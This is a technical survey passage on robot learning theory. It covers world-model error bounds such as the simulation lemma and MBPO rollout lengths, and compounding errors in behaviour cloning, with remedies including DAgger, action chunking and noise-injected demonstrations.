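For policy training, the important question is how far the return predicted by the model can be from the real one. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh answered it in 2002 with a result now known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value and no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the predicted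 reward. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total difference between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state, which means that the model puts at most a share $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in the wrong place. Then for any policy, the real return $V$ and the model's prediction $\hat V$ satisfy

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

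The square appears because the prediction can go wrong at roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and each mistake can affect up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ of later reward. Errors in the reward don't affect later states, so they contribute only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the maximum return is 100 and the effective horizon is 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 Hz. If the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step ($\epsilon_T=0.02$), the bound is 99, so the predicted return could be wrong by almost the maximum return.

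Lobel and Parr found that the old proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace another 1% at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track the probability that the model and reality still share. At least a fraction $q = 1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it survives each step, so at least $q^t$ is left after $t$ steps, and the bound becomes

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-q\gamma}$$

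In the example this is about 50 instead of 99. With only 0.1% misplaced, the two bounds are 9.0 and 9.9.

A hypothetical walking robot and its model show that no smaller bound is possible. The real robot earns a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 1% chance per step of entering a state with no further reward, such as lying on the floor. The error is the same size if the real robot has this risk and it is missing from the model.

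The lemma is hard to apply to real machines because it uses the worst error over all states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that instead averages the error over the states that the policy visits inside the model, but a test on recorded data doesn't measure that average. The lemma also ignores how far the predicted state is from the true one. If the robot and the model are both deterministic and the model misplaces a joint by a thousandth of a radian, their next-state distributions don't overlap, and $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2. Lipschitz bounds account for distance, so they are more informative for small errors in smooth motion.

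### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used a similar bound to decide how long imagined rollouts should be. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the expected share of probability that the model misplaces on the states of the policy that collected the data, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure in the same way how far the new policy's actions differ from that policy's. If training uses full-length rollouts, the real return $\eta$ and the model's return $\hat\eta$ satisfy

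$$\eta \;\ge\; \hat\eta - 2 r_{\max} H\,\big[\gamma H(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi) + 2\epsilon_\pi\big]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and both errors at 0.001, the real return could fall short of the prediction by 60 out of 100.

Their method, model-based policy optimization, avoids long rollouts. The robot acts and stores the states it visits. The program retrains the model on this data, draws stored states at random, and runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from each one. It then updates the policy on these imagined steps, and the cycle repeats. However long the task is, no prediction is more than $k$ steps away from a real state. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the states of the new policy, then

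$$\eta \;\ge\; \eta^{\text{branch}} - 2 r_{\max} H\,\big[\gamma^k H\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\big]$$

where $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ is the return estimated from the short rollouts. The first term in the brackets shrinks as $k$ increases, while the second grows. One more step improves the bound only while $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi=0.002$ and $\epsilon_{m'}=0.001$, the best length is 69 steps, and the possible shortfall is 34 instead of the 40 at $k=0$. If the model's error is as large as the change in policy, the best length is zero.

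Nobody knows $\epsilon_{m'}$ in advance. The cautious substitute is $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$, but then each extra model step adds at least twice as much error as it can remove, so the bound is always tightest when the model isn't used. Janner and colleagues instead measured how quickly the model's error rose as the policy changed, and found that it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. The theorem alone doesn't justify using a model, so the justification depends on this measurement.

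In simulated tests with Hopper, a one-legged robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, 200-step rollouts worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. The models also tended to underestimate the real return, whereas one would expect them to overestimate it if the policy were exploiting their errors.

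When a task gives a reward only at the end, short rollouts that start early never reach it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, where they used imagined rollouts to improve a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm motions. They started the rollouts mostly from states near the end of the task, then gradually moved to earlier ones. Each prediction covers five control steps, so the model feeds its own output back only a few times in a 50-step rollout.

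### Training on the model's own predictions

A developer can also make the training inputs resemble the inputs the model will later receive. Tang and colleagues do this with a latent world model, which compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts those numbers instead of pixels. They start with a window of recorded states, have the model predict the next ones, put those predictions into the window and repeat. In each round, they compare every prediction in the window with the recording and adjust the network to reduce the differences.

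One study compared this method with one-step training on a set of long simulated tasks, where each model had to predict 100 control steps. The fidelity of the last decoded image rose from 15.5 decibels with one-step training to 25.2 with this method. The starting policy succeeded in 52.0% of trials, compared with 61.4% after training in the one-step model and 71.2% after training in the other model.

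Bardhan and colleagues retrain Ctrl-World with reinforcement learning. The model first generates up to nine clips from its own output, so its history contains realistic errors. From that history it generates 16 alternative continuations. A scoring program compares each with the recorded video, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over 11 seconds of generated video, the retrained model came closer to the recording than the original model did in about 98% of comparisons, though both still got worse with time. Simply training the model to reproduce the recording from its own error-containing history gave nearly the same quality, so the reinforcement learning itself may contribute only a small part of the gain.

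They also fine-tuned a policy on 50 rollouts from each model and ran it on a real arm. Average progress through a block-picking task was 0.35 before fine-tuning, 0.56 with rollouts from the original model and 0.67 with rollouts from the new one. With five trials on each of four blocks, the difference between the two models could easily be luck.

This kind of training has a weakness that better image scores can hide. Suppose the model places a cup two centimetres too far left. The recording shows the cup in its true place, so the training rewards a prediction in which the cup slides back, although no real cup would do that. The model can therefore learn to shrink errors more strongly than the real system does, and its rollouts may then look stable where the robot is not. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, still lists compounding prediction errors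 among the field's open challenges.

### Ensembles that penalize uncertainty

Several networks trained on different random samples of the same recordings tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different predictions where data are scarce. Janner and colleagues trained seven such networks and picked one at random for each predicted step, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any single network.

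*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adds an ensemble to the Robotic World Model, using the members' average as the prediction and their variance as a measure of uncertainty $u$. A common way to use such a measure is to train the policy on the reward $r-\lambda u$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily uncertain states are penalized. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) instead ends an imagined rollout once five prediction heads disagree by more than a set threshold. This allows longer rollouts in states where the model is less uncertain, without fixing the rollout length $k$ in advance.

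The five heads can agree and still be wrong. If the recordings contain no falls, all five may predict that a stumbling robot will stay upright, and the penalty for disagreement will be small even if the robot is about to fall.

### Replanning from fresh observations

A planner that measures the robot's state before every action discards most of its long prediction, so large errors in that prediction may do no harm. Suppose a deviation follows $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, but the learned model is $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$. With no action, the model predicts that the deviation will grow 38-fold in 20 steps, but it actually grows 6.7-fold. To remove the deviation, the planner chooses $u=-1.2x$ and plans no further action. This actually leaves a tenth of the deviation, with the opposite sign. If the planner measures the state and plans again at every step, the deviation shrinks tenfold each time. If it carries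 out the rest of its original plan without measuring again, the remainder grows by 10% per step and is larger than the original deviation by step 26.

This remedy works only for a controller running on the robot, because training a policy inside a model provides no fresh observations to correct the rollout.

Frequent replanning also can't make up for a planning horizon that is too short. In the tests in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that used five-step rollouts and predicted everything after the first observation succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning at every step raised this only to 30%. With 30-step rollouts, which were long enough to reach the goal, the success rate was 36% from the first observation alone and 52% with replanning at every step. The longer rollouts helped even without feedback, and feedback added more when the rollouts could reach the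 goal.

### When better prediction does not improve planning

Researchers often choose between models by their one-step error. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested this practice while reproducing LeWorldModel, a latent world model, on its simplest task, TwoRoom. A dot has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner tries hundreds of action sequences in the model and keeps the one predicted to end nearest the goal.

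Singh compared two models trained for the reproduction with the one LeWorldModel's developers released (middle row below). One-step error is relative to a model that predicts no movement, and each percentage comes from 50 trials.

| One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
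| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Planning was better with more accurate models for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for far goals. With 50 steps allowed, the two accurate models overshot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than random actions did. Singh suspects that a more accurate model drives the planner towards extreme actions, but didn't test this. The planner also executed 25 steps before replanning, so a 50-step attempt contained only two plans and little chance to correct an overshoot.

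A comparison of three models on one task can show that one-step error sometimes ranks models wrongly, but not that inaccurate models generally plan better. Each model came from a single training run. The least accurate one also took one past frame as input while the others took three, and that difference alone might explain the result. Another finding in the same paper, from an experiment with a design fixed in advance, is also a reason for caution. With one model, the planner reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals in the other room, but the gap shrank to 13 points when Singh corrected the scale of the actions, and it disappeared with a different model.

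Other 2026 work supports the narrower claim on more tasks. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) tracked a latent world model during extra training, with three random seeds. In one environment, the first pass through the data cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints, the error fell by another 15%, but its correlation with planning success was −0.01. One-step error may therefore be useful for identifying a poor model but not for choosing between decent ones. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), a new model had 1.5 to 2.2 times the one-step error of LeWorldModel but planned better in all four environments.

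Even when measured over several steps, prediction error is not a reliable guide to closed-loop success. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) varied a scaling factor in the models' transitions. On one arm-reaching task, a change that increased the five-step error also increased closed-loop success. Among models matched for five-step error, success still differed, and which models did better depended on the task.

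Average prediction error does not show which predictions affect the choice of action. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) demonstrates this by adding noise to the model variable that indicates which of two goals is active. The planner failed in 43 of 240 episodes, and in 35 of those it ended in a hazard. Failure depended on whether the noise switched the predicted goal when the planner had to choose between the two, which the total prediction error did not show.

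## Why a policy that fits its demonstrations can still fail

Behaviour cloning has the same weakness as a dynamics model that runs on its own output, because each action the policy takes moves the real robot and so affects the policy's next input. A small error on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will act in states the expert never reached.

### One mistake can cost the rest of the run

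The best-known result on this problem is a proof in Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the horizon. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states on the expert's runs, and let every step cost between 0 and 1. The policy may do anything in states that the expert never visits, so after its first mistake it may incur the full cost of 1 at every remaining step.

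Over $T$ steps, the chance of making a mistake on the expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a mistake costs at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the policy has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path, and the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. If the task takes 200 steps, the bound is 40 out of 200. From 1,000 steps on, it is no lower than the maximum cost, so it carries no information.

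Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no smaller bound holds under these assumptions. Suppose the policy errs only at the first step, with a probability of 10%, and each error ruins the whole run. Its average error rate over 100 steps is only 0.001, but its expected extra cost is exactly 10. If the same average error rate is spread evenly across the steps, the expected extra cost is 4.9. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected extra cost would be 0.1.

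The bound is this pessimistic because it treats every mistake as permanent. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if one wrong action, followed by the expert's corrections, never adds more than $u$ to the total cost. If the expert needs about five steps to recover, $u$ is about 5 and the bound falls from 10 to 0.5. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learned policy visits, which recordings of the expert don't reveal.

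### Fitting whole runs instead of single steps

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the dependence on the horizon can disappear if the policy is trained with the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action. Summed over a demonstration, this loss measures how probable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy, so minimizing it fits the policy to complete runs.

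In a simple case, the limit on the learner's failures does not depend on $T$, the number of steps in a run. Suppose a deterministic expert uses one of a million candidate policies, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with every action in 1,000 demonstrations. A candidate that leaves the expert's path in more than a share $\delta$ of runs would match all 1,000 with probability at most $(1-\delta)^{1000}$. Summing this probability over the million candidates shows, with 95% confidence, that the chosen policy leaves the path in at most 1.7% of runs. The limit is the same for 100 steps or 10,000, because each demonstration tests the policy over a full run. If the task counts only as a success or a failure, the success rate drops by at most 1.7 percentage points.

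The example assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies policies that see less than the expert they copy, and examines whether errors compound because of sampling error or because of misspecification, meaning that no candidate reproduces the expert. More demonstrations reduce sampling error but can't remove misspecification.

For robots, the larger obstacle is that the argument requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly. This is possible when the policy only chooses whether to press a button. But if the expert commands 0.5 radians and the policy commands 0.5001, that counts as a mistake, and the distance that Foster, Block and Misra use between two deterministic policies is then as large as it can be. The simulation lemma has the same problem when the dynamics are deterministic.

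Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that estimates an unknown function, whose slope never exceeds 1, from $n$ noiseless samples. The learner's typical error can be as small as $1/n$, but they prove that the expected share of inputs on which it is not exactly right stays at 100% however much data it has. With that share as $\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=1$, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10,000 for a task whose maximum cost is 100, which makes the bound uninformative. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible, but the rounding errors still affect the robot's motion and can compound.

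### Stable systems that are hard to imitate

A useful measure for continuous actions has to give credit for near misses. The obvious choice is the average distance between the policy's action and the expert's on the expert's states, summed over the run. Call this the training error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it is an adequate measure if the learned policy makes the real closed loop incrementally stable, with constants $C$ and $\rho$. Then, for any cost that changes no faster than the state and action do,

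$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L_\pi)\times \text{training error}$$

where $L_\pi$ is the learned policy's Lipschitz constant. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L_\pi=1$, the extra cost is at most 30 times the training error, however long the task is.

The recordings show the robot under the expert's feedback control, and a policy that almost copies the expert may not keep the robot stable. The main theorem in the same paper shows how badly such a policy can fail in a setting that looks easy. The expert is deterministic, its action is a smooth function of the current state, and the dynamics are also smooth. The effects of disturbances fade exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no controller. The learner receives $n$ noiseless demonstrations, but it doesn't know the dynamics and can't experiment on the robot. It must return a "simple" policy, the paper's term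 for one whose action is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some random noise with the same distribution in every state.

For this setting, the researchers construct a family of problems in which a suitable method achieves a training error of about $\varepsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as a power of $n$. Yet for every method that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem on which the expected extra cost is at least

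$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\; \frac{1}{M L^2}\Big\}$$

Here $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $T$ or $n$, $L$ bounds how fast the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ bounds how fast that slope can change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 after 50 steps, 132 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. If the training error falls as $1/n$, a task 100 steps longer needs about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$ the same.

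Changing the training method doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem places conditions only on the final policy. It also covers offline reinforcement learning and methods that infer the expert's goals, as long as they don't interact with the robot, even if the learner knows the cost function. A companion theorem shows that the damage doesn't come only from very rare runs.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

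The core of the proof is the pair of systems mentioned earlier, which are stable with no control or with their own controllers but not with each other's. They are hard to learn because they produce the same recordings. Each has two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $u$ and $v$. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the next values in system A are

$$x' = 1.25x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = -0.375x + 0.5y + v$$

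and in system B they are

$$x' = -0.9375x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = 0.5y + v$$

The expert for A applies $u=-1.25x-0.375y$ and $v=0.375x$. The expert for B applies $u=0.9375x-0.375y$ and $v=0$. Each expert brings $x$ to zero and halves $y$ in one step.

In the relevant demonstrations, $x$ is zero throughout, so the terms in $x$ vanish. Both experts then apply $u=-0.375y$ and $v=0$, so any recording from A could also have come from B.

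A smooth policy that fits these recordings must behave, near zero, like $u = ax - 0.375y$, and nothing in the data determines $a$. The term in $y$ cancels, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1.25+a$ in system A and by $-0.9375+a$ in system B. The sizes of these factors are:

| Learned value of $a$ | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (as A's expert) | 0 | 2.19 |
| −0.156 (best compromise) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
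| 0 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.9375 (as B's expert) | 2.19 | 0 |

A is stable only if $a$ is between −2.25 and −0.25, and B only if $a$ is between −0.0625 and 1.9375, so no single value of $a$ stabilizes both. Even with the best compromise, an error of 0.001 in $x$ grows to about 0.09 in 50 steps and 7.8 in 100.

System A shows how copying an expert can destabilize a stable system. Without control, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ pulls $x$ back. The expert's term $-0.375y$ cancels that pull. A policy that copies this term must also counter the growth of $x$, as the expert does with $-1.25x$, but no demonstration contains that correction.

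If $x$ stayed at exactly zero, it would never grow. So the other half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert has to cancel a complicated nonlinear push in one step to reach $x = 0$. The learner can only estimate this push, so it lands at a small nonzero $x$, which then grows.

A policy that takes no action would be stable in both systems, but it doesn't reproduce the expert's $-0.375y$, so its training error is large. A simple policy can avoid the instability only by acting differently from the expert in states the expert visits.

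### The simulated comparison

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of system A with four state variables. They used 8,192 demonstrations and ran the policies for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. They scored the policies by the largest deviation in $x$, which the expert holds at zero after the first step.

Plain behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss performed worst. As training continued, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it predicted several actions at once and executed them without taking new observations in between. With these action chunks, the error did not grow exponentially. The researchers attribute this to the system's own stability while each chunk runs.

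Zero or random actions eventually scored better than every learned policy. This was possible because the score doesn't measure whether a policy reproduces the expert's actions. The experiment confirms that the problem occurs with ordinary training on such a system.

### Policies that escape

The theorem's three restrictions (smoothness, no memory and the same noise everywhere) are all necessary. The paper illustrates this with a one-variable system $x' = \pm\rho x + u$, whose sign the learner doesn't know. When $\rho=1.1$, a smooth policy that behaves like $u=kx$ near zero multiplies the error by either $1.1+k$ or $-1.1+k$, and for any $k$ at least one of these is 1.1 or more in absolute value.

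A policy that alternates between $u=-1.1x$ and $u=1.1x$ removes the error within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory can infer the sign from one step and apply the right correction from then on. A policy that changes abruptly can switch between the two rules according to the size of $x$, in bands that get ever narrower as $x$ approaches zero.

Randomness that depends on the state also works, except in rare runs. If the policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between the two rules, a correct guess brings $x$ to zero and a wrong one multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, on average, 1,023 of every 1,024 runs are at zero, and in the remaining one the error has grown about 2,700-fold. For a broad class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove only a weaker limit, which is that the error either grows exponentially or, as demonstrations are added, shrinks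 more slowly than the training error.

Policies that rely on coin tosses aren't practical for robots, but they show that the theorem doesn't extend to every policy. They also make it less surprising that diffusion policies and action chunks can help even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. The researchers leave open exactly when such policies avoid the problem.

### Unstable machines and varied demonstrations

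These workarounds no longer work in general if errors can grow when the robot is left alone. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n,\,1\}$ for every method that learns only from expert recordings, including methods whose policies are abrupt, random or have memory. With $\varepsilon_n=0.001$, the first term reaches 1 after ten steps.

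The construction needs more state variables as the horizon grows, but the number rises slowly, with 43 enough for 100 steps and 61 for 1,000. For comparison, Spot's policy takes 48 numbers as input. Some requirement of this kind is probably unavoidable, since the alternating policy above can handle an unstable system in one dimension.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can get around this bound without different data, such as demonstrations recorded with noise added to the expert's actions.

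Varied data does help, as the pair of systems shows. If some demonstrations had started with $x$ slightly off zero, they would have shown the expert applying $-1.25x$ in A or $0.9375x$ in B, and the learner could have inferred $a$. The general result requires the expert's states at each step after the first to be spread smoothly over a region with as many dimensions as the state space, so that a policy that fits them must also be nearly right in neighbouring states. If the expert also stabilizes the robot, the expert's and learner's policies are smooth, and the training error is small enough, the extra cost of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with $T$, even if the robot is unstable without control.

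However, the guarantee is loose because it contains the factor $C^2/(1-\rho)^2$, which is 100 for $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, and further factors that depend on the number of state variables. Its condition is also hard to meet with skilled demonstrators because they keep returning to the same narrow path.

### How much of this applies to real robots

A lower bound of this kind guarantees only that the learner does badly on at least one problem in a constructed family, and a particular robot may be nothing like that problem. A learner that happened to choose $a=0$ would do well in system B. The theorem also assumes that the learner doesn't know which system it is controlling, which a single step off the demonstrated path would reveal. Starting from $x=0.01$ and $y=0$ with no action, system A moves to 0.0125 and system B to −0.0094. Developers who have a simulator or can run a few trials on the robot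 know more than the theorem assumes.

Low-level controllers also matter. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) proves another exponential lower bound for policies that use only the current state. In its setting, the dynamics and the policies have Lipschitz constants of 1, so the factor $L_s+L_aL_\pi$ from the earlier Lipschitz bound is 2 and a deviation can double at every step.

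But if the action is a target position that the arm reaches almost immediately, the next state depends on the action and hardly on the previous state. The deviation can then grow by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so the total cost is of order $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $2^T\varepsilon$. The cost may therefore grow quadratically with $T$ for a position-controlled arm moving freely, while it grows exponentially for a torque-controlled machine.

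In the same paper, memoryless policies still often succeeded at some tasks. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, diffusion policies that chose each action from the current image succeeded in 69% of trials. On the Robomimic benchmark, they succeeded in 84% of trials at moving a can but only 3% at a two-armed transport task.

In several Libero tasks, the memoryless policy predicted held-out actions about as well as policies that used older observations, yet it succeeded much less often than a policy that executed ten actions at a time. Since the fit was similar, the difference in success must arise during the rollout, plausibly because deviations grow as it proceeds.

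In other tasks, the memoryless policy fails because human demonstrators don't act on the current state alone. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators in Lazzati and colleagues' data paused for several steps at the handle before pulling. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so a policy without memory can't determine how much of the pause is left, and it learns to wait or pull with some probability at each step. Its prediction error was much higher at that point than elsewhere. This is a failure to fit the demonstrations, and the theorems above exclude it by assuming that the expert has no memory.

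Evidence from hardware also supports caution about the metrics developers watch during training. Earlier work had found that validation loss is a weak guide to success. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) builds on those findings by comparing the validation scores of four kinds of imitation policy with 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm. In its training curves for diffusion policies and the closely related flow-matching policies, the loss and the error in the predicted actions move in opposite directions. A diffusion policy's loss measures how well the network removes noise from a corrupted action, not how far the finished action is from the expert's. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore pick one that imitates the expert less accurately, even before any errors compound.

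## Action chunks, noisy demonstrations and corrections as remedies

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how the expert would respond to the policy's mistakes. Developers can collect those responses by asking the expert to correct the policy, or by pushing the expert off course during recording. They can also have the robot execute several actions before the policy uses a new observation. This requires no new data but is safe only on some machines.

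### Corrections in the states the policy reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known correction method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot, and the program stores the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
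4. The program adds the labelled states to all earlier data and trains a new policy on everything. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues' bound $uT\varepsilon$ from the last section uses the error rate in the states that the learned policy visits, and DAgger collects labels in those states. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error, over the states from all $N$ rounds, of the single policy that fits them best. If $N$ is roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

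$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

The proof treats each round as a turn in a prediction game. A learner that retrains each round on all the data collected so far does almost as well, on average over the rounds, as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. Each policy's error is measured on the states that policy itself visits, and at least one policy must do at least as well as the average.

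The growth with $T$ is linear only if the expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, so that the cost $u$ of that action doesn't depend on $T$. If the expert can't recover, for example because the robot has dropped a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is true of the simple linear models in the paper but generally not of neural networks.

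Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. With behaviour cloning, extra laps by the human expert didn't reduce the falls, because most laps looked alike and none showed a recovery. With DAgger and one new lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings didn't show how to get free.

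Labelling is awkward for people because they must give the right action while the policy moves the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe, and that the labels get worse because the robot seems to respond late. In their human-gated version, a person watches the policy, takes full control when it goes wrong, and hands control back once the robot has recovered. This version did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning at driving, in simulation and on a real car.

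### Why executing a chunk can stop errors from growing

The execution horizon is the number of actions in a chunk that the robot executes before the policy takes a new observation. A longer horizon means less feedback, which can help because, as the last section showed, a learned policy's feedback can destabilize a machine that is stable without it. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent this instability.

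Their theorem assumes that the robot is open-loop stable in the EISS sense, with constants $C$ and $\rho$. It treats a chunk as the actions that some policy would take in an internal model of the robot, and requires the policy to stabilize that model with the same constants. The model doesn't have to be accurate. If the executed length $\ell$ satisfies

$$\ell \;>\; \frac{\log\big(\text{a polynomial in } L_\pi \text{ and } C\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

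where $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant, then the error over the whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states. Both errors are sums of squared deviations, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon $T$.

A simplified version of the argument follows from the EISS bound. Suppose two runs start a chunk a distance $d$ apart. The internal model draws them together, so their planned actions at step $k$ of the chunk differ by at most $L_\pi C\rho^{k-1}d$. The real robot also lets the effects of those differences fade. By the end of the chunk, the runs are at most

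$$\big(C\rho^{\ell} + C^2 L_\pi\,\ell\,\rho^{\ell-1}\big)\,d$$

apart. With $C=L_\pi=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the factor in brackets is 1.9 for a single step and falls just below 1 at 35 steps. From that length on, deviations shrink from one chunk to the next.

The required length grows slowly with the policy's sensitivity, rising from 35 steps to 63 when $L_\pi$ is ten times as large. But the length depends heavily on how quickly the robot's own errors fade. At $\rho=0.99$, the same calculation gives 645 steps, or almost 13 seconds at 50 Hz, and few robots could safely run that long without a new observation. These lengths are sufficient, but shorter ones may also work.

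Zhang and colleagues found that much shorter chunks also helped on a version of system A, the stable system from the last section that a close copy of its expert can destabilize. They trained networks on 100 demonstrations to predict 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions, all with training errors of at most $10^{-6}$. Errors still grew exponentially when the policy took a new observation at every step, and longer chunks reduced that growth. The researchers did not train the networks to be stable in any internal model, so the theorem's assumption may be stricter than necessary.

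The theorem's condition applies to the number of actions executed, so its guarantee does not cover a policy that predicts 16 actions but executes only the first before taking a new observation.

### The tool-hang experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tested chunking on tool hang, a simulated task in the Robomimic benchmark in which an arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a neural network instead of a person. It received the complete state and always output the same action for a given state. They used this expert to try to rule out memory or hidden information as the reason chunks help.

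Networks trained on 100 successful runs to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions were tested with different execution horizons (the number of actions executed before the next observation), up to the predicted length. Each setting was tested with three networks, with 50 trials per network. Predicting more actions helped somewhat, and executing slightly more of them before the next observation helped much more, but success declined at long execution horizons. At 20 Hz, executing 32 actions takes 1.6 seconds, during which the controller receives no feedback.

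Lazzati and colleagues measured a similar effect with human demonstrations of the same task. Policies that took a new observation at every step succeeded in 28.0% of trials, compared with 75.2% for policies that executed action chunks.

Zhang and colleagues treat this position-controlled arm as open-loop stable. They found that executing chunks was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose policy has no low-level controller beneath it.

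### Adding noise to the expert's actions

No change to the training method alone can rescue imitation on every unstable machine, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues use a simple procedure. At each step, the expert chooses an action $\pi^*(x)$, but the robot executes

$$\pi^*(x) + \sigma z$$

where $z$ is a random vector no longer than 1 and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The recording stores $\pi^*(x)$ without the noise. Some of the demonstrations, half in the main theorem, contain no noise at all. Ordinary behaviour cloning on the combined data then produces the policy.

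The noise puts the robot into the states that matter most, because it enters through the robot's actions, as a learned policy's mistakes do, and so pushes the robot in the same directions. The data also spreads most widely in the directions in which the machine amplifies errors. In systems A and B from the last section, noise in the action $u$ would push $x$ off zero, and the expert's response would supply the missing correction.

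If the recording stored the noisy action instead, the network would learn the correction from labels with random errors. With limited data, it would fit some of those errors.

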